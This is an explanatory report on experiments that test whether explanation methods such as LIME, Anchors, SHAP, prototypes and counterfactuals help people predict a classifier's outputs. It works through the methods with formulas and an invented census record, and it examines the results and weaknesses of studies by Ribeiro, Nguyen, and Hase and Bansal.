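# Which explanations help people predict a classifier: experiments with LIME, Anchors, prototypes and other types

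## How researchers test whether an explanation helps people predict a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might sort emails into spam and not spam, or loan applications into good and bad risks. Developers usually train a statistical model on examples whose correct category, called the true label, is already known, rather than writing the rules by hand. The model may be accurate even though nobody, including its developers, can say in plain terms how it gets from input to output. Researchers have therefore devised methods that provide an explanation with the output, such as a list of the words that influenced it most or a short rule. One way to test whether people learn from these explanations is to ask them to predict what the classifier will do.

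Most of the experiments use text, such as film reviews that the classifier sorts into favourable and unfavourable, or tables, in which all records share the same named columns. One table that recurs is *Adult* (1996), which the University of California, Irvine (UCI) distributes. It holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, with 14 columns that include age, education, marital status, occupation and weekly working hours. The classifier predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year.

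Most of the classifiers in these experiments were small by today's standards. For example, in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units each on the income records.

### Prediction as a test of understanding

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers mostly judged explanations by a "you'll know it when you see it" standard. They thought the best evidence comes from real users doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, but such trials are slow and expensive. As a cheaper substitute, they proposed simple tasks for lay people that keep the essence of the real work. Two of these tasks are forms of simulation, in which a person tries to predict what a model will output.

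In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output on a new input, whether or not that output is correct. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives the example of the snippet "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". Its true label is negative, but the model gives "negative" a probability of only 0.18 and so classifies it as positive. A person who answers "negative" has understood the review but mispredicted the classifier. The test has to include inputs the classifier gets wrong, because someone who always expects the right answer will mispredict it on those inputs, where its errors do harm.

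In counterfactual simulation, a person starts with an input whose output they already know. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the person says what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Hase and Bansal instead changed the input themselves and asked people to predict the model's output for the changed version, because open-ended answers are hard to collect in bulk. The rest of this report uses the term in Hase and Bansal's sense and calls the changed version the altered input.

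It seems possible to predict a model's behaviour without understanding why it produces its outputs, although Hase and Bansal hold that people who can do the first have achieved the second. For example, someone who notices that an income classifier favours married people might predict it rather well without knowing how it combines its columns. It is safer to infer that a person who has studied the explanations and still cannot predict the output has not learned much about how the model behaves. An explanation could also be useful without improving anyone's score in a simulation test. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, point out that someone whom a program has turned down may want grounds to contest the decision, or advice on what to change before applying again.

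Researchers mainly measure the explanation effect, which is prediction accuracy with explanations minus accuracy without them, in percentage points. If people predict 64 percent of outputs correctly without explanations and 70 percent with them, the effect is 6 points. It can be negative when explanations mislead people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compute the same difference for language models of seven to eight billion parameters instead of small classifiers, but another language model makes the predictions in place of a person.

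### One income record and its explanations

Explanations are either local, meaning they explain the model's behaviour on one input, such as a single rejected loan application, or global, meaning they describe its behaviour in general. Most of the methods below are local. This matters for forward simulation because people must apply what they learned from some inputs to others.

An invented, shortened census record illustrates the differences. It describes a married executive with a bachelor's degree who works 50 hours a week in the United States and has no capital gains. The classifier gives a probability of 0.75 that this person earns more than $50,000. Because this is over the 0.5 threshold, the classifier's output is "above".

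A feature attribution gives each word or column a score for its influence on the output. The best-known method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME generates many random variations on the input, runs each one through the classifier, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving the closest variations the most weight. Formally, it looks for

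$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $x$ is the input and $\xi(x)$ its explanation. The classifier is $f$, and $f(z)$ is the probability it gives to the category in question for a variation $z$. $G$ is a family of simple models, here linear ones, and $g$ is one of them; "arg min" means the $g$ that makes the whole expression smallest. The simple model takes as its input $z'$, a list of ones and zeros that marks which parts of the original input $z$ has kept. $\mathcal{L}$ is the simple model's squared error, weighted by $\pi_x(z)$, which shrinks as $z$ gets further from $x$, so errors near $x$ count most. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, which in practice caps how many words or columns may receive a weight in $g$.

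For text, the ones and zeros mark whether a word is still there. For tables, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) describes how the public LIME code cuts each numerical column into bins and reports a positive or negative influence for each bin. According to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), the default is four bins with equal shares of the data, and a column gets a one if its value falls in the same bin as in the original record. If the explanation is limited to five columns, the result for the invented record might look like the middle column of the table below. The last column shows the result from SHAP, another feature attribution.

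| Column | Value | LIME weight | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | Married | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Education | Bachelor's | +0.15 | +0.11 |
| Occupation | Executive | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Hours per week | 50 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Capital gain | None | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Country | United States | (no weight) | +0.01 |
| Starting value | | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Sum | | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The LIME weights and the starting value add up to 0.72, close to the classifier's 0.75. Suppose a counterfactual simulation test changes "married" to "never married". That column's mark goes from one to zero, so its weight drops out and the sum becomes 0.72 − 0.25 = 0.47. A person who does this arithmetic will predict "below". If the test changed the occupation instead, the sum would be 0.60 and the person would still predict "above". The method is crude in places. "Divorced" gives the same 0.47 as "never married",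 even if the classifier treats the two quite differently, and a cut from 50 hours to 48 doesn't change the sum if both fall in the same bin.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Its scores, added to a baseline, equal the model's output exactly:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

In this formula, $M$ is the number of columns or words, $\phi_0$ is the baseline (the model's average output, before any values are known), and $\phi_i$ is the score of column $i$. To get $\phi_i$, SHAP measures how much the expected output changes once the value of column $i$ is known. This change can depend on which other columns are already known, so SHAP averages it over all the orders in which the columns could be revealed. In the table, the baseline is 0.24, and adding the scores to it gives 0.75.

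Subtracting a SHAP score the way one drops a LIME weight can give the wrong result. For a linear model with independent columns, Lundberg and Lee show that $\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i])$, where $w_i$ is the model's weight for the column, $x_i$ is the value in this record and $\mathrm{E}[x_i]$ is the average value. Suppose the model adds 0.01 for every weekly hour and the average week is 40 hours. A 50-hour week then scores 0.01 × 10 = 0.10. Cutting that week to 30 hours lowers the output by 0.20, twice the score, because the score measures the distance from the average, not from the new value the experimenter picks.

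Integrated gradients, another feature attribution method, moves in small steps from a reference input to the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. Feature attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A result for LIME therefore may not hold for other feature attribution methods.

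LIME's own inventors came to see a problem with it. In Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, they observe that a linear explanation gives no sign of where it stops applying. The word "not" may get a positive weight in a review that calls a film "not bad", and a reader might carry that over to "not good". Their remedy was the anchor, an if-then rule under which the classifier almost always gives the same output near one input. Two quantities describe how good a rule $A$ is:

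$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z \mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\bigr]$$

$$\mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\bigl[A(z)\bigr]$$

$D$ is the distribution from which the method draws variations $z$ on the input $x$, and $D(z \mid A)$ is the same distribution with the rule's conditions held fixed. $A(z)$ is 1 if $z$ meets every condition and 0 otherwise. $\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}$ is 1 when the classifier gives $z$ the same output as $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. Precision is the share of variations meeting the rule's conditions that keep the original output, and coverage is the share of all variations that meet those conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95 and, among the rules that reach it, prefer the one with the widest coverage. A rule can have high precision but low coverage. For example, *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso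 and Garreau, 2023) shows a restaurant review whose anchor consists of the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

For the census table, Ribeiro and colleagues print the rule "United States, married, more than 45 hours a week: above 50,000 dollars". The invented record meets all three conditions. If an altered input changes only the occupation, the rule still holds and the person can answer "above" without any arithmetic. If the altered input changes "married" to "never married", the rule no longer applies. An anchor gives no information about inputs that fail its conditions, so the output could be "above" or "below" and the person has to guess. Anchors and LIME can also disagree. If occupation and education both change, the LIME sum falls to 0.45, which means "below", but the anchor still applies and predicts "above".

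A prototype is a stored or learned example to which the model or the explanation compares the input. For the invented record, it might be a married engineer with a master's degree and a 55-hour week, from the "above" group. Hase and Bansal built a classifier that turns every input into a point in an internal space and scores each category by $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance to that category's nearest prototype. If the nearest "above" prototype is 0.6 away and the nearest "below" prototype is 1.1 away, the scores are about 0.70 and 0.30, and the output is "above". The person in the experiment sees the prototype but not the space, and has to judge whether an altered record still resembles the engineer in the ways that affect the model's output.

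A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In Wachter and colleagues' example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have granted the loan at £45,000. They favour the smallest sufficient change, but note that one decision may have several counterfactual explanations and that the smallest change is not always the most useful. For the invented record, one explanation might be, "Had this person never married, the output would have been 'below'." Another might involve two changes, to a high-school education and a 40-hour week, though a person can at least adjust their working hours.

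Counterfactual explanations are easy to confuse with the altered inputs used in counterfactual simulation. In counterfactual simulation, researchers test whether a person can predict what the classifier does with an altered input. A counterfactual explanation shows the person both an altered input and the classifier's response, to help them predict the classifier. An experiment can therefore use altered inputs to test LIME or anchors without including any counterfactual explanations.

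Some experiments use explanations in ordinary prose. A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. Other experiments offer no ready-made explanation and let people type in their own inputs to see the model's output.

### Four choices that decide what a result means

People's accuracy can rise for many reasons besides a good explanation. Hase and Bansal were the first to combine four safeguards against this problem in one experiment. How far any of the later results can be trusted depends partly on which of these safeguards the experiment used.

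The explained items must differ from the test items. Otherwise the explanation can reveal the answer the person is supposed to predict, a problem called leakage. The LIME display in Hase and Bansal's study, for example, included the predicted output next to the weights. If participants saw that display for the record they were being tested on, they could score 100 percent by copying the output, however poor the weights were. Counterfactual simulation removes most of this risk because people see an explanation of the original input but predict the output for an altered one. Leakage can still occur if a counterfactual explanation names the same change that the test makes.

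Experiments also need a baseline in which people see the same examples and outputs without explanations, because people can learn from the examples alone. After seeing twenty income records, a participant may have noticed that the classifier usually outputs "above" for married people, and may predict 70 percent of new outputs correctly on that basis. If people who also see explanations predict 73 percent correctly, the explanations added 3 percentage points. Without a baseline, a researcher would probably compare the 73 percent with the 50 percent expected from random guessing, and credit the explanations with 23 points. Researchers can measure the baseline in a separate group or in the same people before they see any explanations. Using the same people cancels out differences in ability, but some of the gain may come from practice.

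Balancing by model correctness means choosing test items so that the model is right on half of them. If a classifier is right on nine out of ten film reviews, a participant who ignores it and just judges whether each review is favourable will predict about 90 percent of its outputs, which leaves little room for an explanation to improve the score. On a balanced set, the same strategy scores 50 percent. Similarly, if most altered inputs left the output unchanged, participants could score well by always answering "same as before", so Hase and Bansal sampled altered inputs so that each had an even chance of changing the output. Errors are far more common in a balanced test than in ordinary use, so the raw accuracies do not show how well people would predict the classifier day to day.

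Finally, people should have to answer every item, because a score that leaves out skipped items favours narrow explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues let participants in their anchor experiment choose "I don't know" and counted accuracy only on the items they did answer. Suppose an anchor covers four of ten test records. A participant who answers only those four, all correctly, scores 100 percent. Another participant, who sees a LIME explanation, answers all ten, gets seven right and scores 70 percent. If the first participant had to guess on the other six, they would get three of them right on average and also score 70 percent. Optional answers do measure something useful, since Ribeiro and colleagues are right that people who are confident about a model and often mistaken can hardly claim to understand it. But scores from such tests are comparable only if each is reported with the share of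 items that people answered.

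## LIME and Anchors in the first experiments, 2018

Ribeiro and colleagues reported the experiment with the "I don't know" option in the 2018 paper that introduced anchors. They asked 26 students to predict classifiers' outputs with the help of either anchors or LIME, and anchors seemed to help much more. Nguyen reported the other early experiment in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (2018), which paid hundreds of crowd workers to guess a text classifier's output from highlighted words. Both experiments found much larger gains than Hase and Bansal did two years later with all four safeguards in place, so it matters how much of each gain came from the explanations and how much from the test.

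### Twenty-six students, two explanations each

The students had all taken, or were taking, a course in machine learning. Each worked with two tables, the census data and a table of people released from prison, for whom the classifier predicted whether they would be arrested again. Students first browsed ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations and predicted its output for ten random test records. They then predicted ten records after seeing one explanation, and ten again after seeing a second. Some students had LIME for their first table and anchors for their second, and the rest had the reverse. A LIME explanation had at most five weights, and an anchor had one to five conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues told the students to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

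In the results, precision and coverage measure the students' answers rather than the rules. Precision is the share of a student's answers that were right, and coverage is the share of records the student chose to answer.

| Explanations seen | Income: precision (%) | Income: coverage (%) | Income: seconds per prediction | Re-arrest: precision (%) | Re-arrest: coverage (%) | Re-arrest: seconds per prediction |
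|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 79.6 | 29.8 | 83.1 | 63.5 | 35.7 |
| One LIME | 68.3 | 89.2 | 28.5 | 98.1 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| One anchor | 100.0 | 43.1 | 13.0 | 97.8 | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Two LIME | 89.9 | 78.5 | 37.8 | 72.9 | 63.1 | 24.4 |
| Two anchors | 87.4 | 62.3 | 10.5 | 95.8 | 45.4 | 19.2 |

After seeing one anchor on the income data, students made predictions for fewer than half of the records, all of them correct. They made predictions for nearly nine in ten records after seeing one LIME explanation, but almost a third of those were wrong.

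The students also predicted how a program would answer questions about two pictures, choosing among five possible answers. The difference between anchors and LIME was larger in this task. Precision with one anchor was 93.0 percent on the first picture and 98.9 percent on the second, compared with 57.5 and 76.3 percent with LIME. On the first picture, precision with LIME was lower than the 61.5 percent students reached with no explanation. LIME also made them more willing to answer, and they answered 71.5 percent of the questions with it, compared with 39.8 percent without it.

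The students were also faster with Anchors in every comparison, and 21 of the 26 preferred them. Many said applying a rule was easier than combining weights, especially when they had two explanations to keep in mind.

The precision figures are less reliable than they look. With LIME on the re-arrest data, precision fell from 98.1 to 72.9 percent after a second explanation, which is hard to explain except as noise or confusion. The coverage figures are consistent with 13 students and ten records each, so the 97.8 percent precision for one anchor on the re-arrest data is based on only about 32 answers.

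### Why a rule with a stated scope makes people careful

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, argued that an explanation should let people predict a model often, accurately and with little effort. Linear weights can make people's predictions less accurate because they don't state which records they apply to. An anchor includes a condition that anyone can check against a new record. For example, one of their anchors for the income data was that the classifier almost always predicts "below" for people with no education beyond high school.

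The invented census record from the previous section shows how easily people can apply weights to records they don't cover. Suppose the next record describes an unmarried surgeon with a doctorate, a 60-hour week and large capital gains. If 60 hours falls in the same bin as 50, the hours keep their weight of 0.10 and no other weight applies. Adding the starting value of 0.20 gives 0.30, which means "below". But the weights came from variations on one married executive, and they contain no information about doctorates or large capital gains. The anchor (United States, married, more than 45 hours) does not apply to the surgeon, so a careful reader answers "I don't know".

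In the 2018 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues also tested this argument with simulated users, programs that mechanically applied explanations of three kinds of classifier to records from three tables. Applying each LIME explanation to every record predicted the classifier's output correctly for 66 to 81 percent of records, depending on the table and classifier, compared with 93 to nearly 100 percent when each anchor was applied only to records that met its conditions.

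Ribeiro and colleagues then tried a more cautious LIME program, which answered only when the weights pointed clearly one way. It could match the anchors' precision, and at that precision neither method covered consistently more records. For the neural network on the income data, a LIME explanation covered 17.3 percent of records and an anchor 7.6 percent. For the neural network on a table of loans, a LIME explanation covered 5.4 percent and an anchor 16.6 percent. So the weights seem to hold about as much usable information as the rules, but it is hard to know when to stop using them. The right threshold for the cautious program ranged from 67 to 91 percent, and Ribeiro and colleagues had to look at the test data to set it, so no real user could have known it.

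Anchors have clear boundaries, but many are narrow. For one record that the classifier put just over the threshold, with a probability of 0.57, the anchor needed nine conditions, including age, race, sex and occupation. Such a rule applies to almost nobody else, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be the better choice in such cases.

In the simulations, even ordinary anchors covered only about a tenth of the income records on average, yet students answered 43.1 percent of records after seeing one anchor. They may have seen unusually broad rules. Such rules exist, since the best two anchors in the 2016 paper together covered 65 percent of the same data. Or the students may also have used the ten predictions they had browsed at the start.

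### If the students had answered every record

The Anchors experiment meets some of the four safeguards. The students made predictions for new records, which ruled out leakage. It also had a baseline, because the students browsed unexplained predictions and took a first test. Hase and Bansal wrote that no earlier evaluation had compared explanations with the same examples left unexplained, which seems a little harsh on this experiment. But everyone took the tests in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

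Ribeiro and colleagues did not balance the records between those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. This probably mattered little on the income data, because students without explanations were right only 54.8 percent of the time even when they felt confident. On the re-arrest data the same figure was 83.1 percent, and students may have been guessing what really happened to the person rather than what the classifier would output.

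Skipping is the more serious problem. A rough correction is to assume that students would have guessed right on half the records they skipped. Their scores over all records would then have been about as follows.

| Explanations seen | Income (%) | Re-arrest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 71 |
| One LIME | 66 | 77 |
| One anchor | 72 | 62 |
| Two LIME | 81 | 64 |
| Two anchors | 73 | 71 |

The advantage of anchors disappears. People predict better with anchors than with LIME in two of the four comparisons and worse in the other two, and on the re-arrest data they do only as well with two anchors as with no explanation. These numbers are only a guide, because students might do better than chance on the records they skipped. But anchors also show no advantage on the pictures. Students with LIME answered about 41 percent of all the questions on each picture correctly, counting skipped questions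 as misses, while students with anchors answered 30 and 27 percent correctly.

Anchors did help people recognise when they could predict the classifier, which is useful if they can pass doubtful cases to someone else. Anchors probably also saved time, although some of the saving may have come from people skipping cases, since they could see at a glance when a rule didn't apply. The experiment gives little reason to think that anchors gave people a better overall picture of the classifier than LIME did.

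### Guessing the output from highlighted words

Nguyen's experiment used a small neural network, trained once to sort film reviews into positive and negative and once to sort newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist. Workers on a crowdsourcing site saw a text with ten or twenty words highlighted and guessed the classifier's output, knowing that it was sometimes wrong. They made 8,100 guesses about reviews and 7,200 about messages.

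Nguyen compared several ways of choosing which words to highlight. One was LIME, run with either 500 or 5,000 random variations on the text. Another, word omission, deletes one word at a time and measures how far the probability of the output falls. Saliency uses the gradient, which measures how steeply the output responds to a small change in each word's value. For comparison, some workers saw words highlighted at random.

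| Highlighted words | Film reviews: correct guesses (%) | Newsgroup messages: correct guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.2 | 61.6 |
| LIME, 500 variations | 79.8 | 74.0 |
| LIME, 5,000 variations | 85.1 | 76.1 |
| Word omission | 86.8 | 74.4 |
| Saliency | 85.1 | 79.0 |

LIME's gain of 33 points on film reviews would be far larger than almost any in the later literature, but a high score on this kind of test doesn't show that people could predict the classifier on the next review. The workers were guessing the output for the same text whose explanation they were looking at, and LIME had picked the words in that explanation because they favoured that output. If the explanation picks out "funniest" and "hilarious", the classifier presumably called the review positive. This problem is called leakage, and *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) suggests checking for it by testing whether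 an observer can predict the output from the explanation alone. As that paper also points out, a leaking explanation isn't necessarily a bad one.

The random highlights are also a poor baseline. No group saw the text without highlights, and random ones seem to have misled people. On film reviews that the classifier got right, workers with ten random words highlighted guessed its output only 57 percent of the time. Anyone reading for the reviewer's opinion should have done far better, so the workers were apparently going by the highlights. A worker who ignored the highlights and always named the true label would have scored 62 percent on reviews and 69 percent on messages, because the classifier was right on that share of the sampled texts. LIME with 5,000 variations beats those scores by about 23 points on reviews and only 7 on messages.

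Knowledge of the true label cannot account for the film result, however. On reviews that the classifier got wrong, workers who saw ten words from the better version of LIME still guessed its output correctly 80 percent of the time. Someone who always named the true label would have scored zero on these reviews. Nguyen also replaced some of the ten saliency words with random ones, and accuracy fell from about 86 to 65 percent as the share of replacements rose to 80 percent. So the saliency words did carry information about the output that people could use.

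Workers could predict the classifier's answer from the highlighted words only when those words made sense to them. In one film review that the classifier wrongly labelled positive, the highlights included "quentin" and "clint", names it had learned to associate with good reviews. Most workers guessed "negative". In a message from the atheist newsgroup, the highlights included "thank", "mail" and "seminary", which are more common in the Christian newsgroup. The classifier labelled the message Christian because of those words, but workers read the message and guessed "atheist".

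This may be why automatic scores for explanations predicted human accuracy so poorly. One score is the share of words that a program must delete, most important first, before the output changes. Another is the average fall in the output's probability as the program deletes the top ten words. On film reviews, the correlation between this second score and workers' accuracy ranged from 0.15 to 0.37, depending on whether the review was positive and whether the classifier was right. Nguyen calls the correlations moderate, though by most standards they are weak. The correlation was −0.16 for correctly classified newsgroup messages in one of the two categories, so explanations with better automatic scores helped people slightly less there.

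### What the highlighted words leave out

LIME and Anchors both highlight a few words in a text, but they can highlight different words. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, compared them on classifiers so simple that the right explanation is known in advance. One classifier calls a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gives weight to all three, with the most on "good". The anchor is just "good", because that word is enough. A classifier that looks only for "good" gets the same anchor. If "good" were removed from the review, the first classifier would still output "positive" and the second would not. A person who had seen only the anchor could not predict which would happen.

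Anchors can leave a necessary word out of a rule when the text repeats that word many times. If a classifier labels a sentence positive only when it contains both "very" and "good", the anchor for "Food is very very very very good!" contains both words. With a fifth "very", the anchor usually shrinks to "good". Anchors tests a rule by removing each word outside it with a probability of one half, treating every repetition separately. Four copies of "very" all disappear one time in 16, so the rule "good" has a precision of 93.75 percent and misses the 95 percent threshold. Five copies all disappear one time in 32, so the rule passes with 96.9 percent. Someone who learned that rule would wrongly expect the classifier to label "Food is good" positive. LIME avoids this problem because it removes all copies of a word together.

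These results are for the released Anchors code, which replaces removed words with a placeholder. The 2018 paper describes replacing them with similar words. But Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) report in *A Sea of Words* that their findings also hold when a language model supplies the replacements.

LIME does well on simple text classifiers. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) proved that for a linear classifier, LIME's weights are roughly proportional to each word's true contribution. They also found that the weights can depend on a setting that nobody has a principled way to choose, which controls how quickly variations of the text lose influence as they differ more from the original. In one review, the weight of the word "came" changed from negative to positive as this setting rose.

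Lopardo and Garreau tested LIME and Anchors on linear classifiers of restaurant, Yelp and film reviews, comparing the words each method highlighted with those that contributed most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.94 to 0.96 for LIME. For Anchors it was 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on film reviews. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anchors, since an anchor is meant to be sufficient and need not contain the most important words. When a classifier is confident, many short rules also pass the threshold and the released code picks among them at random, so two people could get different accurate rules for the same review. In a separate test by Lopardo and colleagues, the overlap for Anchors on Yelp reviews rose from 0.35 to 0.80 when they kept only the reviews to which the classifier gave a probability below 0.75.

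## Five explanation types on film reviews and income records

In the 2018 experiments, Nguyen's workers could often infer the classifier's output from the highlighted words, and Ribeiro and colleagues' students could skip records they found hard. Hase and Bansal prevented both when they tested LIME, anchors, prototypes and two other types of explanation on film reviews and income records, and they found smaller gains. Across all their results, weighted by the number of responses, explanations raised people's accuracy by an average of about 3 percentage points. LIME raised accuracy much more on income records, as did prototypes in counterfactual simulation, but both results come from few people and are less reliable than they look.

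### The students and the two tests

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because some of the explanations involve probabilities. The students worked in person, on spreadsheets, for $15 an hour. Two failed a screening test and one finished suspiciously fast, which left 29, the number given in Hase and Bansal's slides. Ten of them returned for a second session with different data and a different type of explanation, bringing the total to 39 user tests and 2,166 responses.

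Each of the ten combinations of explanation type and data type got at least three full tests. The remaining students tested the composite, a mixture of the other four explanation types. The film reviews were single sentences from a set of 10,662. A neural network classified them and labelled 81 percent of unseen reviews correctly. The income classifier was right on 83 percent of unseen records.

Every student took both a forward and a counterfactual test. The forward test had four phases:

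1. The student studied 16 examples with their true labels and the classifier's outputs, but no explanations.
2. With the examples out of sight, the student predicted the classifier's output for 32 new inputs, or 16 if time was short.
3. The student went back to the same 16 examples, now with an explanation for each.
4. The student predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again, still without looking at the examples.

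The explanation effect is the accuracy in phase 4 minus the accuracy in phase 2.

The counterfactual test had no study phase. The student saw 16 or 32 inputs, each with its true label, the classifier's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the classifier's output for the altered version. The student then repeated the predictions with an explanation of the classifier's output for each original input.

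A program altered the inputs at random. In an income record, it gave one to three columns new values. In a review, it swapped words for others that occur in similar contexts, changing no more than five where possible. It generated 10,000 variations of each input and picked one at random from those with the required output, so that half the altered inputs kept the original output and half did not.

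One item from the LIME group's spreadsheet shows what the students had to do. A review began "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys", and the classifier had wrongly called it negative. The altered version replaced "cynical" with "crass" and "serious" with "deliberate". LIME gave "cynical" a weight of −0.18, and the five weights and the starting value added up to 0.41, below the 0.5 needed for "positive". LIME gives no weight to words that aren't in the original review, so the student had to decide how to treat "crass". Dropping the weight for "cynical" would raise the total to 0.59 and lead the student to answer "positive", while assuming that "crass" counts against a film about as much as "cynical" would keep the total at 0.41 and lead to "negative".

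Hase and Bansal write that any improvement between the two rounds must come from the explanations, which seems slightly too strong. Students answered every item twice, and in the forward test they also read the examples twice. No group did the second round without explanations, so the study did not measure how much repetition alone helps. It probably helped little in the forward test, where accuracy did not rise on average, but the counterfactual gains could include some benefit from a second try.

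Later studies have used the same two tests. For example, *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) applies them to explanations written by a language model, and *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses them to compare rules, weights and a hybrid of the two.

### What each group saw

Hase and Bansal illustrate the explanations with the review "Despite modest aspirations its occasional charms are not to be dismissed." The reviewer liked the film, but the classifier labeled the review negative.

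The LIME group saw five weighted words. "Charms" and "modest" had small positive weights, while "dismissed", "occasional" and "despite" had negative ones, the largest being −0.18 for "despite". Adding these weights to a starting value of 0.24 gave −0.02. A probability can't be negative, but LIME's linear approximation can overshoot, and the student could still tell that the classifier firmly predicted a negative review. The anchor group saw a rule made of words from the review.

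Hase and Bansal built the other methods themselves, adapting ideas from image recognition. Their prototype model scores each category by how close the input is to the nearest of that category's prototypes (40 for reviews and 20 for income records). Each prototype is the internal representation of one training example, so the model can show a real review or record. Because only the nearest prototype counts, one example is enough to explain an output. For the review above, the student saw the prototype "Routine and rather silly", with a similarity of 9.96 out of 10.

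The prototype display could also list up to six words or columns that mattered most for the match. A word's importance score is how much the model's output falls when the program blanks it out. A table column cannot be blanked out this way, so the program uses the rest of the record to estimate how likely each possible value is, then compares the real output with the average over those values. The display showed only scores above a small threshold. No word in this review scored that high, so the student saw a very similar sentence with no indication of what made it similar.

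The decision-boundary method produces a counterfactual explanation and shows the route to it one edit at a time. The program generates 10,000 variations on the input, keeps those with the opposite output, and picks the one with the smallest distance from the original:

$$d(x_1, x_2) = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[x_{1j} \neq x_{2j}] + \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert^2$$

The sum counts the words or columns that differ, and $h$ is the classifier's internal representation of an input. The second term is small enough that it only breaks ties between variations with the same number of edits. The program then makes the edits one at a time, always choosing the one that least changes the evidence margin, which is the classifier's score for "positive" minus its score for "negative".

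The example review starts with a margin of −5.21. Changing "occasional" to "rare" raises it to −3.00, and changing "modest" to "impressive" raises it to +0.32, which makes the output "positive". The student saw both steps. If a route had more than four steps, the student saw only the last four.

The composite combined all four types because each might supply information the others lacked. To save space, it showed the full set of changes that reversed the output but left out the steps in between.

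### Which model the prototype group predicted

LIME, anchors and the decision-boundary method can explain any classifier, but the prototype method works only for a classifier with prototypes built in. Hase and Bansal made that classifier by replacing the last layer of the ordinary network with a layer of prototypes and retraining. So the prototype group may have been predicting a different model from the other groups.

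Hase and Bansal do not say directly whether the prototype group was predicting the prototype model rather than the ordinary classifier, but most of the evidence suggests that it was. They call the prototype method "itself a neural model that also produces an explanation". For the composite, they froze the layers copied from the ordinary classifier so that the prototypes would reflect that classifier, a precaution they did not take for the prototype group. In the instructions with their code, they also write that they gathered the test items "using trained neural and prototype models".

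However, everyone working on the same kind of data received the same inputs. When Hase and Bansal discuss individual reviews, they mark the prototype group's answers against the same correct output as the other groups' answers. These facts could both be true even if there were two models, as long as the models agreed on those reviews.

The two models were about equally accurate, at 80.6 and 80.9 percent on reviews and 81.9 and 83.5 percent on income records, but their outputs could still differ. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 19 percent of reviews could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 38 percent of them, depending on how much their errors overlap. Such disagreements would matter most on inputs the classifier got wrong, which made up half the test inputs.

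If the prototype group did predict its own model, a larger effect for prototypes than for LIME could mean that the explanations were better or that this model's behaviour was easier to convey. The two methods also differ in how they could be adopted. A bank could add LIME to a classifier already in use, but would have to replace the classifier to get prototypes of this kind. The accuracies suggest that the replacement would perform nearly as well.

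Hase and Bansal estimated each group's starting accuracy with a statistical model that pulls it towards the average of all groups. This is sensible when the groups are small and face the same task. But if the prototype model was easier to predict from the start, the adjustment would make that group's starting accuracy look too low and its gain too large. If the prototype model was harder to predict, the error would go the other way.

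### Results by kind of data and by test

Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted 62.7 percent of outputs on reviews and 70.7 percent on income records. The next table gives the effects of the explanations in percentage points. The number after each ± is half the width of the 95 percent confidence interval, and p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if explanations had no effect.

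| Explanation | Film reviews | p | Income records | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | .834 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | .014 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | .704 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | .234 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | .421 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | .711 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | .756 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | .271 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | .486 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | .952 |

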